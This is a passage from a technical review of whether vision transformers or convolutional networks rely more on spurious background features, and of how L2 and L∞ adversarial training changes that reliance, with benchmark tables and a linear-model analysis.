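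Ghosal and colleagues note that one might expect transformers to pick up more spurious correlations for this reason. According to *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022), the more common conjecture is that exchanging information across the whole image gives transformers more robust features. Comparing models pretrained on different amounts of data could show which view is right. If transformers must learn from data what convolution has built in, they should do badly after a small pretraining run and gain more than convolutional networks from a large one.

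### Fine-tuning on Waterbirds and CelebA

Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned three ImageNet-21k-pretrained ViTs and three BiT-M models with the same pretraining on Waterbirds, with no special treatment of the rare groups. They did the same on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to distinguish gray hair from other hair. Of the 4,010 people with gray hair in the training set, 3,208 are men, so gender is the spurious feature.

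The table gives worst-group accuracy on each dataset, averaged over three runs. Its last column shows how often a correct prediction on Waterbirds stayed correct when the background changed.

| Model | Parameters | Waterbirds | CelebA | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 million | 89.3% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.8 million | 85.5% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6 million | 71.7% | 88.6% | 77.6% |
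| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 million | 80.5% | 89.8% | 92.9% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 42.5 million | 77.5% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 23.5 million | 75.1% | 87.7% | 88.9% |

On Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 beat the largest BiT by almost 9 points with fewer than half the parameters, and ViT-S/16 beat BiT-M-R50x1, which is nearly the same size, by 10 points. Both gaps are large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 2 points. On CelebA, both gaps were about 4 points. The result for the smaller pair is less certain because each model had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

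ViT-Ti/16 did worse than every BiT model on Waterbirds. Unlike the other models, it hadn't fully learned the training set, where its worst-group accuracy was only 81.6%. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to its small size.

The two families were fine-tuned differently. ViT-B/16 was trained for 2,000 steps, the smaller ViTs for 1,000 and the BiTs for 500, and the initial learning rate was ten times higher for the ViTs. Rare groups take longer to learn. When Ghosal and colleagues followed ViT-S/16 during fine-tuning, its average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 passes through the Waterbirds training set, but its accuracy on the minority examples (birds on the unusual background) rose until about the 50th. The BiTs' training ended at roughly that point, since 500 steps of 512 images amount to about 53 passes. They had reached 100% accuracy on every training group by then, so they weren't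 obviously undertrained, but a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

### Swapped and empty backgrounds

To measure consistency, Ghosal and colleagues pasted each cut-out bird onto one water scene and one land scene, which gave 11,788 pairs of images. The measure is

consistency = (birds classified correctly in one image and given the same label in the other) / (birds classified correctly in the first image).

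ViT-B/16 led BiT-M-R50x3 by only 1 point in consistency, compared with 9 points in worst-group accuracy. One reason is that consistency averages over all birds, most of which are landbirds. The number of pairs also equals the number of photographs in the whole Caltech-UCSD collection, so the pairs probably include birds from the training set, which these models already classify perfectly on their training backgrounds. Consistency may understate the difference on new birds, but it does suggest that the two networks are about equally consistent on a typical bird.

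The gap was much larger in a test on scenes without birds. Ghosal and colleagues showed the fine-tuned networks empty land and water scenes and computed an energy score, a measure of confidence based on all the class scores. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bird picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen empty scene (50% is chance level). ViT-B/16 reached 91.0% and ViT-S/16 87.0%, but the three BiTs reached only 59.0% to 63.4%, which means their confidence was nearly as high for empty scenes as for pictures with birds.

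The equivalent test on CelebA used photographs of bald men, who have the spurious feature but no hair to classify. ViT-B/16 and BiT-M-R50x3 differed by only 3 points on this test (88.4% against 85.3%). The large difference on empty scenes may therefore be specific to backgrounds, or to the way these BiTs score pictures without an object.

### How rare the exceptions are

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the ViTs' advantage to learning more from the few training images that break the correlation. To test this, they removed different fractions of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land before fine-tuning ViT-S/16 and BiT-M-R50x1. Both models performed worse as more images were removed, but BiT declined faster and was close to random guessing with 90% of them gone. ViT-S/16 performed better than BiT at every level of removal.

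In the 2024 journal version, Ghosal and colleagues shrank all four groups by the same proportion, which kept the correlation equally strong. At a tenth of its original size, the training set had 480 images, including five of waterbirds on land. They compared BiT-M with DeiT-III, a later version of DeiT with an improved training recipe, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. DeiT-III-Base led BiT-M-R50x3 by 2 points on the full dataset (82.5% against 80.5%) and by 8 points at a tenth of the size (60.6% against 52.2%).

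Both experiments support the view that transformers learn more from rare exceptions, but the advantage is limited. DeiT-III-Base still lost 22 points when the dataset shrank. Without pretraining, both ViTs and BiTs fit the full training set perfectly but had near-zero worst-group accuracy on the test set.

### The reversal after ImageNet-1k pretraining

The convolutional BiT models did better than the transformer DeiT-B/16 when Ghosal and colleagues switched to models pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. On Waterbirds, DeiT-B/16 reached a worst-group accuracy of 44.6%, compared with 63.5% for BiT-S-R50x1 and 60.3% for the much larger BiT-S-R50x3. Consistency was also lower for DeiT-B/16, at 71.9% compared with 78.7% for BiT-S-R50x1. They concluded that transformers pretrained on little data are more likely to memorise the training examples and capture spurious correlations. This fits the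 prediction that transformers have to learn from data the properties that are built into convolution.

The journal version weakens that conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues replaced DeiT with DeiT-III and several other transformers, and DeiT-III-Base reached 69.6% after ImageNet-1k pretraining, ahead of all three BiT-S models. DeiT-III-Base and DeiT-B/16 have essentially the same architecture and about 86 million parameters each, so the 25-point difference between them must come mainly from how they were trained. The journal version now describes both transformers and convolutional networks as more prone to memorising after small-scale pretraining, and no longer describes transformers as worse.

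Other transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k varied just as widely. Among those with roughly 22 to 28 million parameters, worst-group accuracy ranged from 46.7% for the original DeiT-S/16 to 67.8% for the small version of the Robust Vision Transformer, designed to withstand image corruptions. The convolutional networks of this size, BiT-S-R50x1 and ConvNeXt-T, fell within that range at about 63%.

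Some CelebA figures also changed between the versions. In the preprint, BiT-S-R50x1 had a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% and BiT-S-R101x1 had 90.2%, both higher than the DeiTs. In the journal version, they have 83.1% and 84.9%, both lower than the two smaller DeiT-IIIs. BiT-S-R50x3 stayed at 88.3%. More pretraining data therefore appeared to make the two smaller BiTs worse on CelebA in the preprint, but appears to help them in the journal version. For this reason, the reversal on CelebA is best left out of the argument. The main results for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k did not change.

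### Attention maps and masked attention

To find out why ViT-B/16 did so well, Ghosal and colleagues combined the attention weights of all its layers and marked the patches that received the most attention. Patches across the image attended most to the bird's beak, claws and plumage, even when a waterbird stood on land. ViT-Ti/16 also attended most to the bird in the common combinations of bird and background, but it attended most to the background when a waterbird stood on land.

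In the journal version, Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern in a convolutional network, BiT-S-R50x1. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the bird in common combinations of bird and background, but highlighted the background for a waterbird on land. The heatmaps thus seem to reflect how well a network performs on the rare groups, whatever its architecture.

Pinto and colleagues show directly that self-attention can settle on a shortcut. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. A network could learn the task from either half. After fine-tuning, they replaced one half with random content and measured accuracy again:

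- With random photographs, nearly every network stayed above 99%.
- With random digits, accuracy fell to about 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Both architectures learned the digits and ignored the photographs, except for ViT-L/16, a very large transformer, on which the photographs had a small effect. Its accuracy was 95.7% when the photographs were random and 52.8% when the digits were random. In ViT-B/16, the attention around the digit grew stronger from layer to layer. Attention weights can therefore move towards whatever predicts the label most easily, which is consistent with the less favourable prediction for transformers.

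To test whether attention over long distances matters, Ghosal and colleagues ran a masked-attention experiment in the preprint. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 as usual, with unrestricted attention, then added a mask at test time that let each patch take in information only from patches within a set distance. The class token could still exchange information with the whole image. As the permitted distance shrank, worst-group accuracy and consistency fell steadily on both Waterbirds and CelebA. At a distance of 2, the network misclassified every image in the smallest group. They concluded that global attention is crucial to robustness to spurious correlations.

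The drop in consistency is evidence that the restricted network probably relied on the background instead of simply calling every bird a landbird. A network that did the latter would also fail on all waterbirds on land, but its consistency would be 100% because changing the background would never change its answer.

The experiment still can't show what caused this. ViT-B/16 was trained with full attention, and the mask changed how information was mixed in every block, so later blocks received vectors unlike any in training. Recognising a bird may depend on a longer chain of processing steps than recognising water. If so, almost any disturbance inside the network would impair bird recognition first. A fairer test would apply the mask before fine-tuning, or ideally before pretraining, so that the network could adapt to it.

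Swin transformers come close to such a test. From the start of pretraining, they exchange information only within small windows of patches and shift the windows between layers, so that information gradually spreads across the image. Ghosal and colleagues found that Swin-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5% on Waterbirds, only 2 points below ViT-B/16. Swin differs from ViT in other ways too, but the result makes it unlikely that attention must span the whole image in every block. The journal version doesn't include the masked-attention experiment.

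The way a network calculates its attention weights has also had modest effects. *Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of attention in ViTs on three small image datasets, testing them with corrupted data rather than misleading backgrounds. The best was doubly stochastic attention, which limits both the total attention a patch can give and the total it can receive. When the training images were corrupted, whether or not the test images were too, its accuracy was 0.1 to 3.8% higher in relative terms than that of the next best kind.

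### Giving both architectures the same recipe

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe, which covers the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the number of passes through the data and the augmentation. They trained a ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) and a DeiT-S (about 22 million) on ImageNet-1k for 100 passes each, and both reached about 77% accuracy. They then changed the ResNet's recipe one part at a time. They also used distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher).

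Their tests used ImageNet-A, which contains difficult natural photographs, and ImageNet-C, which contains images with blur, noise and other damage. These tests did not isolate the effect of backgrounds. The table gives an error score for ImageNet-C, so lower is better.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 |
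| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50, student of DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 |
| DeiT-S, student of ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 10.9% | 49.3 |

Copying the whole DeiT-S recipe helped the ResNet only a little. The best recipe kept the ResNet's optimiser but adopted DeiT-S's learning-rate schedule and two of its three augmentation methods. It closed about a third of the gap with DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and more than half on ImageNet-C. Distillation didn't remove the rest. Bai and colleagues also built a hybrid that fed the output of a small ResNet into transformer blocks. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A but scored below DeiT-S. They concluded that the remaining advantage comes from the transformer's architecture.

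On another test, the training recipe explained the whole difference. Bai and colleagues covered up to 10% of each image with four textured patches chosen to mislead the network. ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of the altered images correctly, and DeiT-S 47.7%. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% once they trained it with RandAugment, which applies random distortions, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels. Patches differ from natural backgrounds, but the result is a good reason to be careful about crediting self-attention with general robustness to distractions.

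Pinto and colleagues raise two objections to this kind of comparison. First, using the same training recipe for both models can put one model at a disadvantage, because DeiT normally trains for 300 epochs and loses accuracy when it gets only 100. Second, ImageNet-A is unfair to ResNets because its images were selected for being hard for them. Bai and colleagues partly answered the first objection by repeating the test with 300 epochs, comparing DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which is about twice as large and about as accurate on ImageNet. DeiT-S was still ahead, though by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A.

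The same training recipe can also have opposite effects on the two architectures. The clearest example is in the journal version of the Waterbirds study, where Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-III-Small and BiT-M-R50x1 with various augmentations. The two models are similar in size, and both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table shows their worst-group accuracy.

| Augmentation added in fine-tuning | DeiT-III-Small | BiT-M-R50x1 |
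|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 75.1% |
| RandAugment | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| Mixup (blending two images) | 79.6% | 62.8% |
| CutMix | 77.6% | 40.8% |
| Erasing random rectangles | 72.5% | 75.9% |

The two networks perform almost equally with the default settings, but the transformer leads by 37 points with CutMix, and the convolutional network leads by 3 with random erasing. CutMix can paste a rectangle showing only water into another image and give that image part of the rectangle's original label, which could teach a network to use the water. This doesn't explain why CutMix didn't harm DeiT-III-Small, though that model's pretraining had already included strong augmentation. Using the same training recipe for both networks doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and using CutMix for both would greatly exaggerate the difference between the architectures.

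### Modernised convolutional networks

Transformers differ from ResNets in more than self-attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) applied three other features of transformer design to convolutional networks. They cut the input into patches, enlarged the filters, and used fewer activation and normalisation layers (the steps that transform and rescale a layer's outputs). The resulting networks, which had no attention, were at least as robust as transformers on out-of-distribution images. The 2021 study, which Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie also worked on, had credited transformers' robustness advantage to self-attention-like architecture. The later result suggests that much of the advantage came from the rest of the transformer's design.

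ConvNeXt is a family of convolutional networks that takes many design choices and much of its training recipe from transformers. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared ConvNeXt-B with a ViT-B/16 trained by the DeiT-III recipe. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, where each reached 85.5% accuracy. A second pair, trained as CLIP models on the same 400 million image-text pairs, reached 66.3% and 67.0%.

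They used ImageNet-X, in which people have marked how each image differs from what is usual for its class. The 16 factors include pose, style, lighting and background. For each factor, they calculated

error ratio = (error rate on images with the factor) / (error rate on all images).

A network with 85.5% accuracy has an error rate of 14.5%, so a ratio of 2 for a factor would mean that it misclassifies 29% of the images with that factor. The two supervised networks differed noticeably only on style and on objects partly hidden by a person. The CLIP pair differed on style, darkness and images with several objects. Neither pair showed a clear difference for the background. ImageNet-X doesn't replace the background with a misleading one, so this is weaker evidence on spurious features than a background swap would give. Vishniakov and colleagues also note that they used published models, so they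 couldn't control the number or quality of the images each network saw in training.

### Equal data, size and computation

The most closely matched comparison on Waterbirds is between Swin and ConvNeXt. In the journal version, Ghosal and colleagues tested three sizes of each. At each size, the two models have nearly equal parameter counts and use the same number of operations per image. The table gives worst-group accuracy by pretraining dataset.

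| Parameters | Swin, ImageNet-1k | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k | Swin, ImageNet-21k | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 50.7% | 63.2% | 78.5% | 69.6% |
| About 49 million | 62.5% | 67.6% | 83.2% | 74.2% |
| About 87 million | 61.7% | 66.1% | 87.5% | 76.7% |

After ImageNet-21k pretraining, Swin leads ConvNeXt by 9 to 11 points at every size, so part of the transformers' advantage remains when data, size and computation are held fixed. After ImageNet-1k pretraining, ConvNeXt leads by 4 to 13 points, so the reversal also remains for this pair. Swin gained 21 to 28 points from the larger dataset and ConvNeXt 6 to 11, as one would expect if transformers had more to learn from data. But DeiT-III, also a transformer, gained only 11 to 13 points, while BiT, a convolutional network, gained 12 to 20, so the gains don't divide simply between self-attention and convolution.

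The comparison also does not fully hold the training recipe fixed. Swin and ConvNeXt have similar but not identical pretraining recipes, and the BiT results show that a single fine-tuning choice can change worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points. ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-Base share an architecture and a pretraining dataset but differ by 7 points, which is not far short of Swin's lead over ConvNeXt.

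The more recent *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) found no advantage for transformers on Waterbirds. It compared networks of 20 to 30 million parameters, with 16 trained copies of each architecture. The best transformer, Swin, and the best convolutional network, an updated ConvNeXt, both had a worst-group accuracy of about 52%, with no significant difference. The paper presents this as correcting Ghosal and colleagues' claim that transformers are more robust. However, all its models were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and the earlier study hadn't found a general advantage for transformers with that pretraining either. The result therefore doesn't show whether transformers are more robust after pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

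The networks rank differently when they are not fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Pinto and colleagues measured the background gap on ImageNet-9 for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The three ConvNeXts had the smallest gaps, from 2.9 to 3.6 points, followed by the ViTs and Swins at 4.0 to 4.5 points and the BiTs at 4.5 to 7.0. With 4,050 test images in each version, a one-point difference between two gaps is close to what chance could produce, so ConvNeXt's lead over the transformers is uncertain. The BiTs may have been at a disadvantage because the images were resized and cropped the same way for all networks. With the image preparation recommended for each model, the smallest BiT reached 26.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 23.3% for ViT-B/16.

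Even so, the 11-point lead that Swin-Base has over ConvNeXt-B on Waterbirds does not appear on ImageNet-9. The networks tested on ImageNet-9 had only ordinary ImageNet training, while those tested on Waterbirds had also been trained on a small dataset with a strong spurious correlation. The remaining advantage of transformers therefore probably comes from how they adapt to such a dataset after large-scale pretraining, not from a general tendency of self-attention to ignore the background.

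## Adversarial training

Robust ResNets are trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs, but they have the same architecture as ordinary ResNets, so any systematic difference in how much the two rely on spurious features comes from training. In the noise tests, adversarial training appeared to increase this reliance, although on Salient ImageNet-1M this happened only at the higher training limit. A linear model shows how adversarial training can have this effect, and why the effect depends on the kind of change the attacker can make.

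### The objective and the attack limits

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

min_w E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; w) ].

The inner step finds the change δ to an image x with label y, and the outer step adjusts the weights. The number ε limits the size of the change, and p determines how to measure that size:

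- **L1:** the sum of the absolute changes to all values.
- **L2:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- **L∞ (L-infinity):** the largest change to any single value.

A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 values between 0 and 1. An L∞ limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. An L2 limit of 3 lets the attacker switch nine values from 0 to 1, or change all 150,528 by about two levels. The robust ResNets in the noise tests were trained with L2 limits.

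The inner step has no exact solution for a neural network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back inside the limit if necessary. Training on ImageNet commonly uses three of these moves per image.

### How an attack penalises large weights

For a linear model, the inner step does have an exact solution. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, θ·x = Σ_i θ_i x_i, and its loss is the squared error. A change δ to the features shifts the prediction by δ·θ, and Hölder's inequality limits this shift:

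|δ·θ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The attacker can always reach this limit and can choose the sign that pushes the prediction away from the label. The largest possible squared error is therefore

max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} (y − θ·(x + δ))² = (|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖_q)².

The attack adds ε‖θ‖_q to the absolute error, where ‖θ‖_q is the dual of the norm that limits the attack, so it acts as a penalty on the size of the weights. The table shows the effect for two features, first with all the weight on one and then with the weight split equally.

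| Attack limit | Attacker's best move | Added error, weights (1, 0) | Added error, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Change only the feature with the largest weight | ε | 0.5ε |
| L2 | Change features in proportion to their weights | ε | 0.71ε |
| L∞ | Change every feature by ε | ε | ε |

If a core feature and a spurious feature both predict the label, a model that splits its weight between them is harder to attack with L1 or L2 perturbations than one that uses only the core feature. Splitting the weight does not help against L∞ attacks.

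### A worked example

Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature equals the label, x_c = y, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1, x_s = y + n. The model predicts a·x_c + b·x_s. As a simplification, a ridge penalty p(a² + b²) stands in for the L2 attack, so training minimises

(1 − a − b)² + b² + p(a² + b²).

The first two terms are the expected squared error. Setting the derivatives to zero gives pa = 1 − a − b and (1 + p)b = 1 − a − b, and therefore

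b/a = p/(1 + p).

The last two columns of the table give the share of examples whose prediction has the wrong sign, assuming normally distributed noise. In the reversed case, the spurious feature is −y + n.

| Penalty p | Core weight a | Spurious weight b | Ratio b/a | Errors, correlation intact | Errors, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.2 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
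| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% |

Without a penalty, the model does not use the spurious feature, because the core feature alone predicts the label perfectly. With a penalty of 1, the model still makes almost no errors on ordinary test data, but it misclassifies about one in six examples when the correlation is reversed.

The ridge penalty exaggerates the effect of weak attacks. If r is the error y − θ·x, the exact loss under an L2 attack is r² + 2ε|r|‖θ‖₂ + ε²‖θ‖₂². The middle term, which a ridge penalty with p = ε² leaves out, adds to the penalty for using a noisy feature. If the label is also normally distributed with variance 1, the exact attack leaves the spurious weight at zero until ε exceeds 1/√π, or about 0.56, whereas the ridge penalty already gives a ratio of 0.2 at ε = 0.5. Adding a little noise to the label removes this threshold, so even the weakest attack increases the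 spurious weight.

### The theorem and its simulations

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out the exact loss for any number of features. Two of them had worked on both noise tests, whose results this paper tries to explain. Its theorem makes three assumptions:

- The features X follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ.
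- The label is Y = θ_opt·X + W, where W is independent, normally distributed noise with variance σ_w².
- Core and spurious features are separate entries of X, and θ_opt gives weight only to the core features.

The adversarial loss is then

c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

with c₁ = √(2/π), c₂ = 1 − c₁² and σ_θ² = (θ − θ_opt)ᵀΣ(θ − θ_opt) + σ_w². Here σ_θ is the standard deviation of the model's error on unaltered data. The loss is convex, which means that a numerical search won't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

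This is the paper's only theorem. It implies that the best weights under attack generally differ from θ_opt and can include spurious features, but it doesn't establish when they do. The paper's claims about the three norms come from minimising the formula numerically for two core and three spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the squared weights, Σ_spurious θ_i² / Σ_all θ_i². In the worked example, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a share of 0.2.

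Under L1 and L2 attacks, this share rose with ε. Under L1 attacks, it levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, because giving all features the same weight works best against a strong L1 attack. Under L∞ attacks, the share stayed at zero when the core and spurious features had the same scale, but rose once the spurious features were scaled up enough. An L∞ attack adds error in proportion to the weights, and a feature that is three times as large needs only a third of the weight to make the same contribution, so the attack does less damage through it.

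Another simulation compared a model trained on all the features with one trained on the core features alone, before and after randomly disturbing the correlations. Either model could have the lower loss on undisturbed data, but the one trained on all the features was consistently more vulnerable to the disturbance. In the L∞ case, the scale of the spurious features was set to 3.

They acknowledge that core and spurious features can overlap in real images, as when the spurious feature is an object's colour, and that the theorem concerns the expected loss, not training on a limited number of images. A deep network also learns its own features, so adversarial training can change the features as well as their weights.

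### Tests on trained networks

To test the theory, Moayeri and colleagues used 20 published robust networks trained on ImageNet. The set has one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five L2 and five L∞ limits. Clean accuracy fell steeply as the limits grew. The table gives the figures for ResNet-50, which reaches 75.8% with standard training.

| L2 limit | Clean accuracy | L∞ limit | Clean accuracy |
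|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.1% | 0.5/255 | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 1/255 | 72.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 2/255 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 4/255 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 8/255 | 54.5% |

Two of the tests swapped backgrounds. On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L∞ networks had a larger background gap than the standard networks. On Waterbirds, the researchers trained a linear probe on each network and compared its accuracy on common and unusual combinations of bird and background. The difference was larger in all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks than in their standard versions.

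The evidence is therefore strong for L2 training and weak for L∞ training, where five or six out of ten is about what chance would produce, although the gaps generally grew with the limit. The noise tests gave similar results, with RFS falling under both kinds of training but RCS falling only under L2. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture, without having measured it, that spurious features have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet-1M, because with 1,000 classes a small change to a background is enough to make it fit another class.

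The low clean accuracy of robust networks makes the gaps harder to interpret, because a network that is often wrong has less accuracy to lose. In relative terms, ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. But the robust network's clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower, and a weak classifier might rely more on backgrounds even without adversarial training. A fairer comparison would use a standard ResNet of the same size and equally low accuracy.

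Moayeri and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing accuracy on two altered test sets with accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains images that are corrupted throughout but keep the correlations. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was roughly the same for all networks, but the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for the robust ones. The researchers conclude that robust networks do worse only when spurious correlations break. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because ObjectNet also varies rotation and viewpoint, and a chair lying on its side looks different whatever the background.

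Moayeri and colleagues also tested Wide ResNet-50, which has more filters per layer, and one L2 network from each of five other convolutional families: ShuffleNet, MobileNet, VGG, DenseNet and ResNeXt. The results were broadly the same. In Wide ResNet-50, an L2 limit of 5 increased the background gap by half. But some L∞ versions appeared to rely less on spurious features than the standard network, which they say their theory doesn't explain. The mixed L∞ results also make it less surprising that Hesse and colleagues, who averaged over many models, found a difference of only one point between standard and adversarially trained ones.

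Another kind of artificial background gives less clear evidence. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) kept the object from each photograph and used an image generator to paint a new background from a text prompt. The accuracy of robust ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 fell significantly. But the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 also fell, from 98.5% to 85.5% on a set of 1,000 images with textured backgrounds, so a drop in the robust networks doesn't by itself show that they rely more on the background than ordinary networks do.

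Malik and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would mislead an ordinary ResNet-50, which then classified only 2% of the images correctly. Robust networks did better on these backgrounds the larger their training limit was. This may simply mean that backgrounds designed to fool one network work less well on a very different one.

### Spurious features that protect against attacks

If adversarial training leads a network to use spurious features because they make it harder to attack, a reliable spurious feature should also protect a network given only standard training. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made most images in the first five classes redder and most in the other five greener by adding 0.25 to every value in one colour channel. In the strongest version, 95% of the images followed this rule. They trained ResNet-18s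 in the standard way and attacked them on test images with the same colour rule.

Networks trained with a stronger correlation had higher clean accuracy, as expected from an extra clue. The benefit was greater under attack, where the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large as on clean images. Using brightness as the spurious feature gave a similar result. The linear model suggests that the benefit is greater under attack because the attack is too small to undo the shift. A shift of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, while the largest L∞ limit in the ImageNet tests allows a change of only 8.

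Backgrounds had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned robust networks on ImageNet-9 images whose backgrounds either matched the class or were random, then attacked each network on test images of the same kind. Every network was more accurate with matching backgrounds, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack.

These results contradict the view that networks are vulnerable to attacks because they rely on spurious correlations. The disagreement may arise partly because the two sides mean different features. Moayeri and colleagues note that earlier work attributed the vulnerability to patterns too faint for people to see, while their own examples are visible. The protection also lasts only as long as the correlation holds, so a network that uses red to resist attacks will do worse when the colours are reversed.

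### When L∞ perturbations reduce reliance

More recently, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which L∞ perturbations have the opposite effect. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* studies a linear classifier with two features. The core feature is normally distributed around μ₁y, where the label y is 1 or −1. The spurious feature is distributed around μ₂y in a fraction ζ of the training examples and around −μ₂y in the rest. The larger μ₁ or μ₂ is compared with the spread of its feature, the more easily that feature separates the two classes.

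They replaced adversarial training with a procedure in two stages:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Move every training example by ε in the direction that most harms this classifier, then train a second classifier on the moved examples.

They compared the two classifiers on unaltered test data in which the spurious feature was right half the time. The outcome depended on the strength of the correlation and on which feature separated the classes better:

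- When the correlation was very strong and the spurious feature separated the classes better, both L2 and L∞ perturbations could lower accuracy.
- When the correlation was moderate, L∞ perturbations raised accuracy over a wide range of feature strengths.
- When the correlation was very strong but the core feature separated the classes better, L∞ perturbations could also raise accuracy.

L2 perturbations brought no consistent gain. Simulations with synthetic data agreed with the theory, and so did a version that computed new perturbations at every training step, as standard adversarial training does. The simulations matter because the paper's printed formula for accuracy after perturbation can give values above 1, so it must contain a mistake.

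A simplified calculation, using a least-squares classifier instead of the paper's accuracy-maximising one, shows why the strength of the correlation matters. A feature's signal is defined here as the average of its product with the label. The core signal is μ₁ and the spurious signal is (2ζ − 1)μ₂. An L∞ perturbation lowers both by ε, so the smaller signal loses a larger share. The table uses μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1.5 and ε = 0.1.

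| Training examples that follow the correlation | Core signal | Spurious signal | Relative weight of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.00 → 0.90 (−10%) | 0.75 → 0.65 (−13%) | Falls |
| 95% | 1.00 → 0.90 (−10%) | 1.35 → 1.25 (−7%) | Rises |

In this simplified version, L∞ perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature whenever (2ζ − 1)μ₂ is smaller than μ₁, while L2 perturbations always increase that reliance. An L2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Because the spurious feature is inconsistent, it has a small weight relative to its signal, so it loses a smaller share of that signal than the core feature does.

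### Whether the two results are compatible

The two analyses start from different situations:

| | Moayeri and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting a number from five features | Choosing between two classes from two features |
| Spurious weight after standard training | Zero | Above zero |
| Perturbation | Worst case for the model in training | Worst case for an earlier model, checked against standard adversarial training |
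| Attack size | Varied, up to values where reliance levels off | 0.01 in the theoretical results |
| Measure | Spurious share of the squared weights | Accuracy on balanced test data |

The most important difference between the two models is the weight that standard training gives to spurious features. In the regression model, the spurious features add no information once the core features are known, so standard training gives them no weight, and adversarial training can only leave reliance at zero or raise it. In the two-class model, the core feature sometimes points to the wrong class and the spurious feature provides extra evidence. The standard classifier therefore already uses the spurious feature, and adversarial training can reduce that feature's weight.

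Given this difference, the results are compatible. Both analyses find that training against L2 attacks tends to increase reliance on spurious features, and that training against L∞ attacks does so when the spurious feature is strong compared with the core feature. Moayeri and colleagues describe this strength as scale, while Wang and colleagues describe it as separability and add the strength of the correlation as a second factor. The 2026 paper contradicts only the broader claim that adversarial training always increases reliance on spurious features.

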